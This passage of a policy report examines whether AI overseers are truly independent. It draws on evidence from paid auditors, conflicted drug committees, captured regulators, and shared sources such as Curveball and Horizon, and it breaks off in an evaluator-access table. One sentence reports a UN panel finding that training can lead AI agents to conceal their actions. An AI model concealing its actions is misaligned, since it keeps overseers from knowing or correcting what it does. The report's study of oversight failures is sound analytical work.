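About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few very dirty plants account for part of the effect, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above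 it. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as one package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses. Two comparisons give some hints about these effects, though neither was randomised. The pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began, and a recent visit from the colleges seemed to make auditors more accurate at ordinary plants, but not at plants under the new rules.

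Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often someone repeated their measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. In the formula, random assignment and central payment bring q close to zero, while repeat measurements raise d. A law that copied only one of these parts might not produce the same result.

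Repeat measurement is probably the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team could rerun an evaluator's tests and expose a false report, but both teams would miss a danger that neither knows how to test for. Learning a developer's systems also takes longer than a factory visit, which takes an auditor only about a day. Where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

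### Drug committees and credit ratings

Members of expert committees usually have looser financial ties than auditors do, such as a consulting fee from a company whose product they are judging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and it records their financial interests. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the interests of 1,379 members with their votes. The study covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published it.

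Members whose only financial tie was to the company sponsoring the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias. This may be because someone with several clients depends less on each of them, or because competing companies want different results, so their influences partly cancel out.

The study observed ties that members already had, so it cannot show that money changed their votes. A company may hire an expert who already likes its drug. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that ties to industry may go with expertise, so excluding everyone with a tie could make a committee less competent as well as less biased. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on later research that found little practical effect on vote outcomes. Both results can be true,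 since a committee that votes nine to three for a drug would still have a majority for it without two biased votes among the nine.

An adviser who works for every AI developer is not necessarily neutral. The FDA votes were about individual companies' drugs, on which competitors' interests often differ. But AI developers may all want the same answer on whether the law should require any outside testing, and an adviser with many of them as clients would have the same incentive from each.

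Money can also reach a committee through an intermediary. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has policies against conflicts of interest among the scientific members of its committees. It has given less attention to the patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in organisations that drug companies fund.

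Credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, come closer to the case of a developer buying a certificate. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower pays for its own rating, and under the investor-pays model, the users of the rating pay. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings one agency of each type gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could explain why the two agencies disagreed, but would not explain why they disagreed more when more business was at stake.

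A study by Griffin and Tang, also from 2011, found a similar pattern inside a single agency. The team that monitored ratings internally judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. An assessor should therefore ask which of an overseer's staff deal with the client, as well as where its income comes from.

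Governments have rarely changed who hires the auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### Private verifiers for AI

Several American lawmakers want private organisations to handle much of AI oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading proposals. Under these, the state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify that developers achieve those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball argued for a version that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation.

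Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers could be closer to the technology, and that competition would push them to keep their standards current. This is a serious argument, because a regulator that cannot recognise a danger will miss it even if its funding is independent.

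The proposals differ in what a certificate would do:

| Proposal | Role of the verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
| SB 813 (California) | Developers that met a private organisation's standards would have gained a shield from liability lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
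| Connecticut's AI law | The state may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot, and certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely | Enacted in 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as its sponsor and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the original cosponsors. According to the lawmakers' summary, the bill would set national standards for audits, transparency, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, with requirements that vary with a developer's size.

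Fathom (2026) welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification. CBS News reports that OpenAI also supports it (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A company's support for its own regulation is a reason to check who would choose the verifier, though it doesn't show that the regulation is weak.

AI Frontiers objects that under all three proposals, the developer would typically choose and pay its overseer. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, says the FRONTIER Act is a meaningful step but still lacks truly independent verification. Supporters sometimes offer accounting as a model. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. But companies choose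 and pay those firms too, so the comparison is less reassuring than supporters intend. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud.

Under the proposals, a verifier that certifies a dangerous model could lose its licence. Gujarat's auditors faced the same threat and still missed most violations, but the regulator there considered the audits useless and hardly read them. A federal regulator that repeated some of the tests itself, and withdrew licences when the results didn't match, would make the threat more credible. Congress could also keep the private verifiers and let the regulator assign them.

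Verifiers and courts are normally separate checks, but under the liability shield in SB 813, a lenient certificate could have defeated both, because it would also have stopped the people harmed from suing. The developer's payment to the verifier could then have caused both checks to fail. Connecticut's version leaves courts more room to disagree with the verifier.

### Pooled funds and insurance

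One way to separate assessors from the companies they assess is to have a fund select and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose such a fund, with the leading AI companies each contributing a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. They estimated that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, and assessors would have to move to another company after a set period.

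This plan is close to the Gujarat arrangement, but it has no fixed programme of repeat tests. It would stop any one developer from punishing a strict assessor. It would do less about interests that all the developers share, especially if they could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy would be safer, because a developer could not threaten to leave.

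A single fund can also become a common cause of error. If its selection committee approves only one set of methods, all the assessors may struggle to detect the same dangers. The fund could reduce this risk by reserving some of its money for assessors who use unusual methods.

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, under which an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the harm and so loses money by being lenient. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection system.

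A boiler explosion is a bounded failure. An insurer can lose no more than the capital it has, so if K is its capital and H the harm, a danger with probability P costs it on average:

P × min(H, K)

Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers two dangers. One has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and the other has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. On average, the first costs society $10 million a year and the second costs it $1 billion. But the insurer can't pay out more than it has, so each danger costs it $10 million a year on average, and it has no more reason to prevent the second than the first. If the policy also caps payments at $1 billion, the second danger costs the insurer only $1 million a year, and it has more reason to prevent the first.

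Sharing the risk among many insurers raises K, but a failure in widely used AI systems could produce claims against all the insurers at once. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that insurance incentives are hard to build because AI risks are systemic and global, and they call for strong liability laws to support those incentives. Without such laws, insurers would have to pay little when AI causes harm, so they would have little reason to prevent it. A government promise to cover losses above a limit would protect victims, but it would not give the insurer a reason to prevent those losses.

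Competition could weaken the incentive further. Developers would still choose their insurers, and an insurer that ignored the risk of a rare disaster could charge low premiums and look profitable for years.

Insurance is therefore best suited to harms that an insurer could survive paying for. For those harms, the insurer has a financial reason not to be lenient, so its judgments should correlate less with those of verifiers that developers pay. Insurance gives much less protection against harms that nobody could compensate, so the largest risks would get the weakest oversight if a law replaced other checks with insurance.

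### Donors to the UN's AI panel

Money from donors can raise doubts about an overseer's independence even when no developer hires the overseer. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. The panel had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues said that this was no evidence of capture, but that naming donors does not in itself manage their influence.

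The dispute grew in September, just after the panel published its assessment of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's published safeguards for its AI panel deal mainly with members and staff. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Some members have obvious interests to disclose. One works at Google DeepMind and another at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel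 on AI* (2026). But disclosure to the UN doesn't let outsiders judge how serious a conflict is. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

The panel's conclusions show little sign of leniency towards OpenAI. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel finds that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and that current training methods can lead AI agents to conceal their actions. This is some evidence against a simple bias in the company's favour, though one critical brief cannot rule out bias elsewhere.

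Influence could also affect which subjects an overseer chooses. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's first report gave much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, without explaining how it chose its priorities. They link this emphasis to the research interests of prominent members, not to donors. An assessor who looked only for lenient verdicts would miss this kind of bias, whatever its source.

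The critics have ties too, which they disclosed. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press published the criticism even though it has received grants from the Omidyar Network, to which the panel also has links. A shared funder is a reason to look for correlated failure, but it doesn't prove that any has occurred.

Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions that donors cannot earmark, publishing the amounts and conditions, and having a standing committee that can exclude members from decisions in which they have an interest. Publishing the amounts would be the easiest first step.

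### Questions to ask about money

An assessor can ask each overseer the following questions and check the answers against its contracts and accounts. None of the signs proves the overseer has missed anything, but each is a reason to look at its work more closely.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer, and who can end its contract? | The developer changed evaluators after a critical report |
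| How much of its income comes from one developer? | Losing that client would force it to dismiss staff |
| Does its pay depend on the result? | It earns more if the model passes or the release goes ahead on time |
| Does the fee cover the work? | The price is lower than the cost of running the tests |
| What other ties do its staff have? | They hold shares in the developer, sell it advice or expect to work there later |
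| Does anyone repeat its measurements without warning? | Results cluster just inside the limit |
| Who funds the funder? | A donor also has money in the developer, or the amounts and conditions are secret |
| Who pays if the overseer is wrong? | Its liability is tiny compared with the possible harm |

Knowing who pays each overseer helps show which checks to group together when calculating how often they all miss the same danger. Suppose three verifiers each miss 10% of dangers, and because developers pay all of them, half of each one's misses have a common cause (β = 0.5). All three then miss about 5% of dangers. If a publicly funded body that misses 20% of dangers, twice as many as a verifier, replaced one of them, the joint miss rate would fall to about 1%, but only if the new body's misses were independent of the other two's. Public funding makes that more likely, but the body might still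 hire from the same companies or rely on the same information as the verifiers.

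## Checking for capture by the industry

An overseer is captured when it gradually comes to favour the interests of the companies it oversees. This can happen even if the overseer takes no money from them and no one breaks the law. Capture is harder to detect than payment because there is often no contract to find. It can also affect several overseers at once, since the same few companies deal with all of them.

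### Three routes to capture

The economist George Stigler described capture in 1971 as a kind of exchange. An industry wants things that only the state can give, such as protection from competitors. Politicians and officials want votes, campaign money and, in later versions of the theory, well-paid jobs. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The public tends to lose because each person has little at stake. Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and spare 100 million people $10 of harm each. The rule does twice as much good as it costs, but each developer has far more reason to fight it than any citizen has to defend it.

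Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, described a second route in 2010 and called it information capture. US agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and consider what they receive. Companies can send so much technical material that neither the agency's staff nor smaller groups can keep up. If the staff have 2,000 hours to study comments and the companies send material that would take 10,000 hours to study, most of the companies' claims will get no scrutiny, even if everyone at the agency is honest.

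James Kwak's 2013 theory of cultural capture, based on his study of financial regulators, holds that officials may adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, know them socially or look up to them. These officials sincerely believe what they say, and nobody has offered them anything. A shared outlook may also affect whom an agency hires. An article in ProMarket looked at lawyers who worked in 2019 for the enforcement division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. It identified only five who had previously represented shareholders suing companies, and suggested cultural capture as a possible reason.

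The three routes need different remedies. A rule that officials must wait two years before taking an industry job makes it harder to exchange favours but does not address admiration. Hiring more engineers helps an agency cope with a flood of documents, but hiring them all from the leading developers may also strengthen the shared outlook.

Capture can produce too much regulation as well as too little. Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep out new competitors. Dickinson expects large technology companies to push AI rules in that direction and would rather rely on general law and the courts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against trusting a central AI regulator, but for a different reason. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out rivals, and that other groups whose business AI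 threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, could also sway the regulator. Both arguments are reasons to design a regulator carefully. They don't show that having none would be safer, because a regulator can be useful even if it catches only half of all dangers.

### What would prove capture

People often call a regulator captured just because they dislike its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argue that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that the industry intended and acted to shift policy, and that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. If a regulator drops a rule that developers opposed, the developers may have captured it, or they may have given it good evidence that the rule would not work.

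*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition. Successful lobbying is not capture if the result serves the public, and neither is a policy failure that companies had no part in.

An assessor estimating how much protection a set of overseers gives does not need to prove all of this. Intent matters when assigning blame, but a regulator that is lenient because it lacks trained staff can miss the same dangers as one that is lenient in return for favours. The assessor first needs to find out whether an overseer is lenient, and can then look for the cause to choose a remedy.

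### Two supervisors for the same bank

Leniency is hard to detect from one regulator's records. If a state regulator rates nearly all its banks as sound, the banks may be sound or the regulator may be lenient. Comparing them with another regulator's banks does not show which is true, because American banks can choose their regulator by choosing their type of charter, and weak banks may prefer a lenient regulator.

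Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found a way around this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, final version 2014). Under a 1994 US law, state and federal supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The timetable did not depend on a bank's condition. Each examination ended with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. If both supervisors applied the rules the same way, a bank's average rating should not depend on whose turn it was.

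The researchers used examinations from 1996 to 2010 and found that it did:

| | Federal supervisors | State supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Share of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Banks' ratings tended to get worse when federal supervisors examined them and to recover when state supervisors did. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. After a federal examination, banks held more capital and reported lower profits and more bad loans, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some banks adjusted their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, so the real gap may have been larger than the gap in ratings.

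CSBS (2012), the professional association of state supervisors, objected to the first draft. It told the researchers that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so their examinations are not independent. It also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct, and pointed out that the banks that needed the largest rescues in the financial crisis were mainly a federal responsibility.

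The first objection barely weakens the main finding, because consultation should narrow the gap between ratings, and a large gap remained. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which relies on the same rotation, reports a check that supports treating the assignment of examiners as close to random. The second objection is stronger, but Agarwal and colleagues can partly answer it, because banks that federal supervisors had rated worse than state supervisors did were more likely to get into severe difficulty later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of such difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that leniency caused the trouble.

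The researchers' explanation for the leniency changed. In the abstract of the 2012 version, they named capture by the industry as a partial cause. By 2013 they had found no support for corruption or the hope of later jobs as explanations. State supervisors were most lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently because they wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were stricter. States where more examiners went on to work in finance were also stricter, and the researchers took those moves as a sign of better examiners.

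The study compares the two supervisors only with each other. If both had been equally lenient, their ratings would have matched and the method would not have detected the leniency. This kind of comparison can show that one overseer is more lenient than another, but it can't rule out a bias they share.

It also shows that two overseers protect the public less when they take turns than when both check every time. State and federal supervisors had both examined these banks each time before the rotation began. When they began to alternate, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the programme.

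AI regulators could use the same method by having two evaluators alternate on a developer's models, or by giving both the same models without letting them confer. Suppose they alternate, and each reviews 50 models, with one objecting to ten and the other to five. If the stricter evaluator is right each time and the two sets of models are equally dangerous on average, the other is missing about half the dangers. But with so few reviews, a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Having both review the same models would help, because an assessor could then examine each disagreement.

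### Officials who move to industry

The movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate is called the revolving door. An official who hopes for an industry job might go easy on possible employers, or might be especially strict to show their skill.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both possibilities on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while they worked there. Comparing lawyers who left for a firm with a typical amount of such work and those who left for a firm with considerably more, the second group had won 28% more in damages. Their cases were also about 7% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings, and about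 7% more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

The study also found some signs of leniency, for example among lawyers based in Washington who went to these specialist firms. It covers only cases that the SEC had decided to bring, so it would miss any favour an official did by dropping an investigation before anyone outside heard of it. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this objection in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), saying that the researchers had looked at "only a sliver" of the SEC's work.

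In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests the patents were of lower quality.

The results may differ because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC does not suffer when the SEC is tough, and may get more work. A company applying for a patent gains directly from a lenient examiner. An official who hopes to work for an AI developer is closer to the patent examiner, while one who hopes to join an outside evaluator might benefit from a reputation for finding problems. This comparison is only an inference from two agencies. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and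 Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that findings vary from agency to agency. The number of officials who change sides is therefore a weak measure of capture unless the assessor also knows what their new employers wanted.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

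TEPCO was responsible for the safety of its own plant, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated the plant, and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government. But the safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the parliamentary commission, both TEPCO and the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. TEPCO did not protect the plant in time, and the agency did not make it do so.

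The commission also found that regulators depended on the industry's knowledge. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of power, and then asked the power companies to write the justification.

All three routes to capture were present here. The ministry had a political interest in nuclear power, the operators knew more than their regulators, and everyone believed that Japanese plants were safe. The commission's findings come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than most accusations of capture do, because they describe what safety required, how the industry resisted it and how the regulators gave way. But the commission was investigating a disaster that had already happened, so its report shows how an operator, a regulator and a ministry can all miss the same danger without showing how often this happens.

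### Influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues give an early account of how AI companies influence American policy, based on 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, and it came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in ten, and companies' control of information in nine.

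The influence of status, an idea close to Kwak's theory, came up in seven interviews. One expert said that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they know more than the government. Only one interviewee mentioned companies flooding officials with information.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules designed to shut out competitors. These are the opinions of a small group, and the interviewer showed them a list of possible mechanisms, which may have affected what they mentioned. Regulators also had hardly any AI rules to enforce at the time, so we can learn little from the interviews about how regulators behave once they have real power.

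*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

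This is evidence against the simple idea that companies overwhelm officials with research papers. It is a weaker test of Wagner's theory, which is largely about volume, because the researchers compared comments of equal length and removed attached reports. They could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Companies may also have more influence in private meetings, which leave no public comments to count.

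The AI industry puts considerable effort into lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with the industry.

Companies and their owners also spend money on elections. In 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues reported in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that a new political fund had pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They also reported that Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, although his interests went well beyond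 AI. Developers do not all support the same policies. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

Spending is evidence that companies are trying to influence policy, but not that they have changed it against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But they say their study does not measure the extent of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study provides stronger evidence of attempts at influence than of their effects.

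### Where regulators can find experts

Few people know how developers build and test the most capable models, and many of them work for the developers. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have trouble understanding what it was overseeing. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. Another said that some government posts have no public funding and depend on outside money, which companies can provide.

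Former employees can also be a company's best critics, because they know which records to ask for and which assurances to doubt. Jacob Coxon, who resigned and warned the public, is one example. People who resign in protest are not typical of those who leave for better pay or different work, but there is some broader evidence. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were neither more lenient nor stricter than other SEC lawyers. The bank study suggests that a regulator short of trained and experienced staff may be more lenient, even if its staff have no ties to the industry.

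Banning hires from the AI industry would remove one cause of missed problems but might add another. A regulator can instead keep new recruits away from decisions about their former employers and pay experts enough that they don't need to return to industry. It can also recruit from fields such as aviation safety and computer security, whose experts are used to looking for failures but have not spent their careers at AI developers.

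The larger risk is that every overseer hires from the same two or three companies. Two teams of former developers may both understand the technology well but share the same blind spots, so a less skilled team from elsewhere could be the better second check.

### Questions to ask and signs of capture

Most signs of capture also have an innocent explanation, which an assessor should try to rule out. If several overseers show the same sign, the assessor should assume they tend to miss the same problems until there is evidence that they don't.

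| Question | Sign of capture | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Do two overseers judge the same developer differently? | One is regularly more lenient, especially on matters of judgement | The other is too strict |
| Where do officials go when they leave? | They were lenient towards companies that later hired them | Those companies had better cases |
| Who wrote the reasons for a decision? | The developer did, and nobody checked them | The developer was right |
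| Whom do officials meet? | Almost only companies and their lobbyists | Few other people asked for a meeting |
| What happened to warnings that the developer and the overseer both received? | Neither acted, and neither recorded why | The danger looked minor at the time |
| When does enforcement soften? | When strictness would cost jobs or investment | Companies needed more time to comply |
| Does the overseer's ministry also promote the industry? | Officials responsible for growth can overrule the safety staff | The law protects the safety staff's decisions |

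## Checking where the overseers get their facts

Overseers with different funders and staff will still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same wrong report. The shared source is easy to overlook because agreement between separate bodies looks like confirmation. The strength of that confirmation depends on how many separate observations the overseers relied on.

### Three confirmations or one

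Suppose an assessor gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which means odds of 1 to 4. A typical source confirms such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each separate confirmation multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. After k separate confirmations the odds are:

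(1/4) × 4ᵏ

| What the assessor hears | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three reports from separate sources | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three reports that all repeat one source | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One original report, and two from bodies that check half the time and otherwise repeat it | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |

In the last row, each of the two later bodies would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, so each confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5.

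An assessor who mistakes three repetitions of a claim for three separate confirmations will be 94% sure of a claim that has only a 50% chance of being true. To avoid this, the assessor can ask whether each body would have reported anything different if the claim were false. If not, that body's agreement doesn't change the odds and can be ignored.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers a made-up story that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks.

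A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb traced the story's path in its 2005 report. The German service questioned Curveball but would not give the Americans direct access to him. It passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without establishing whether he was reliable. CIA analysts trusted those reports. In October 2002 the American agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated this claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the invasion began the next month.

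Powell cited four human sources, but the commission found that virtually all the information about the laboratories came from Curveball. Of the other three, one took back his story in October 2003. Another was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts went on using it. Britain's agreement added little, since its assessments of the laboratories also drew on Curveball's account, which had reached London through a foreign service.

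In the autumn of 2002, before the war, a German officer warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing things, but the CIA's weapons analysts kept believing Curveball. His story also shaped how they interpreted physical evidence. In May 2003 the two American agencies presented a pair of captured trailers as strong evidence of the programme, partly because the trailers resembled his descriptions. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to produce hydrogen.

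The error lasted more than four years. Investigators in Iraq exposed it by looking into Curveball's history. They learned that he had lost his job in 1995, about when he claimed the work on mobile laboratories had begun. CIA officers did not question him themselves until March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams estimated in 2025 that courts had convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon's figures.

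Several bodies could have caught the error, but each relied on another:

1. Post Office investigators treated a shortfall in Horizon as proof that money was missing.
2. Prosecutors, who in most cases worked for the Post Office itself, relied on the investigators and on Fujitsu staff who vouched for the system.
3. Courts in England and Wales presumed from 2000 onwards that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held most of that evidence.
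4. Ministers asked their officials about the complaints, and the officials asked the Post Office.
5. The Post Office pointed to its success in court as a sign that Horizon was sound.

The last step was circular because the court had accepted the disputed figures, yet a conviction looked like the court's independent judgement.

Hundreds of subpostmasters were separate sources of evidence. They had seen unexplained shortfalls firsthand, and most had no contact with one another, so their reports together would have been strong evidence against Horizon. But the Post Office handled each complaint as a separate case of dishonesty or carelessness, and told some of the complainants that nobody else was having trouble.

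The subpostmasters exposed the error themselves. Alan Bates and others founded a campaign group in 2009, and 555 subpostmasters later sued the Post Office. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known faults, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019, twenty years after the first installations, the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls and that early versions had not been "remotely robust".

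These two cases are famous because they went so badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a shared source misleads its users. But in both cases, somebody uncovered the truth by examining the original source, after further reviews of reports based on it had achieved little.

### What AI developers give their overseers

Overseers of AI also depend heavily on one source, the developer. A regulator reads documents the developer wrote, an outside evaluator tests the model the developer supplies, and a legislative committee hears the developer's executives. The European Commission's inquiries into the agent incidents of 2026, for example, began with the companies' written replies.

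The chain can be longer when a company other than its developer uses the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators expect a company to know the risks of its own business. A bank that uses an AI agent knows what the agent is for but may not know the model's weaknesses, because the developer may keep them confidential. The developer knows some of these weaknesses but not how the bank will use the model. Other risks appear only when the parts of the system interact, so neither company knows about them in advance. If the bank assures its regulator that the agent is safe, it may just be repeating what the developer told it.

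An outside evaluator can do better than repeat, provided it gets enough access to make observations of its own. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
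| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as yes-or-no statements about its own test results | Minor updates and models with low risk |
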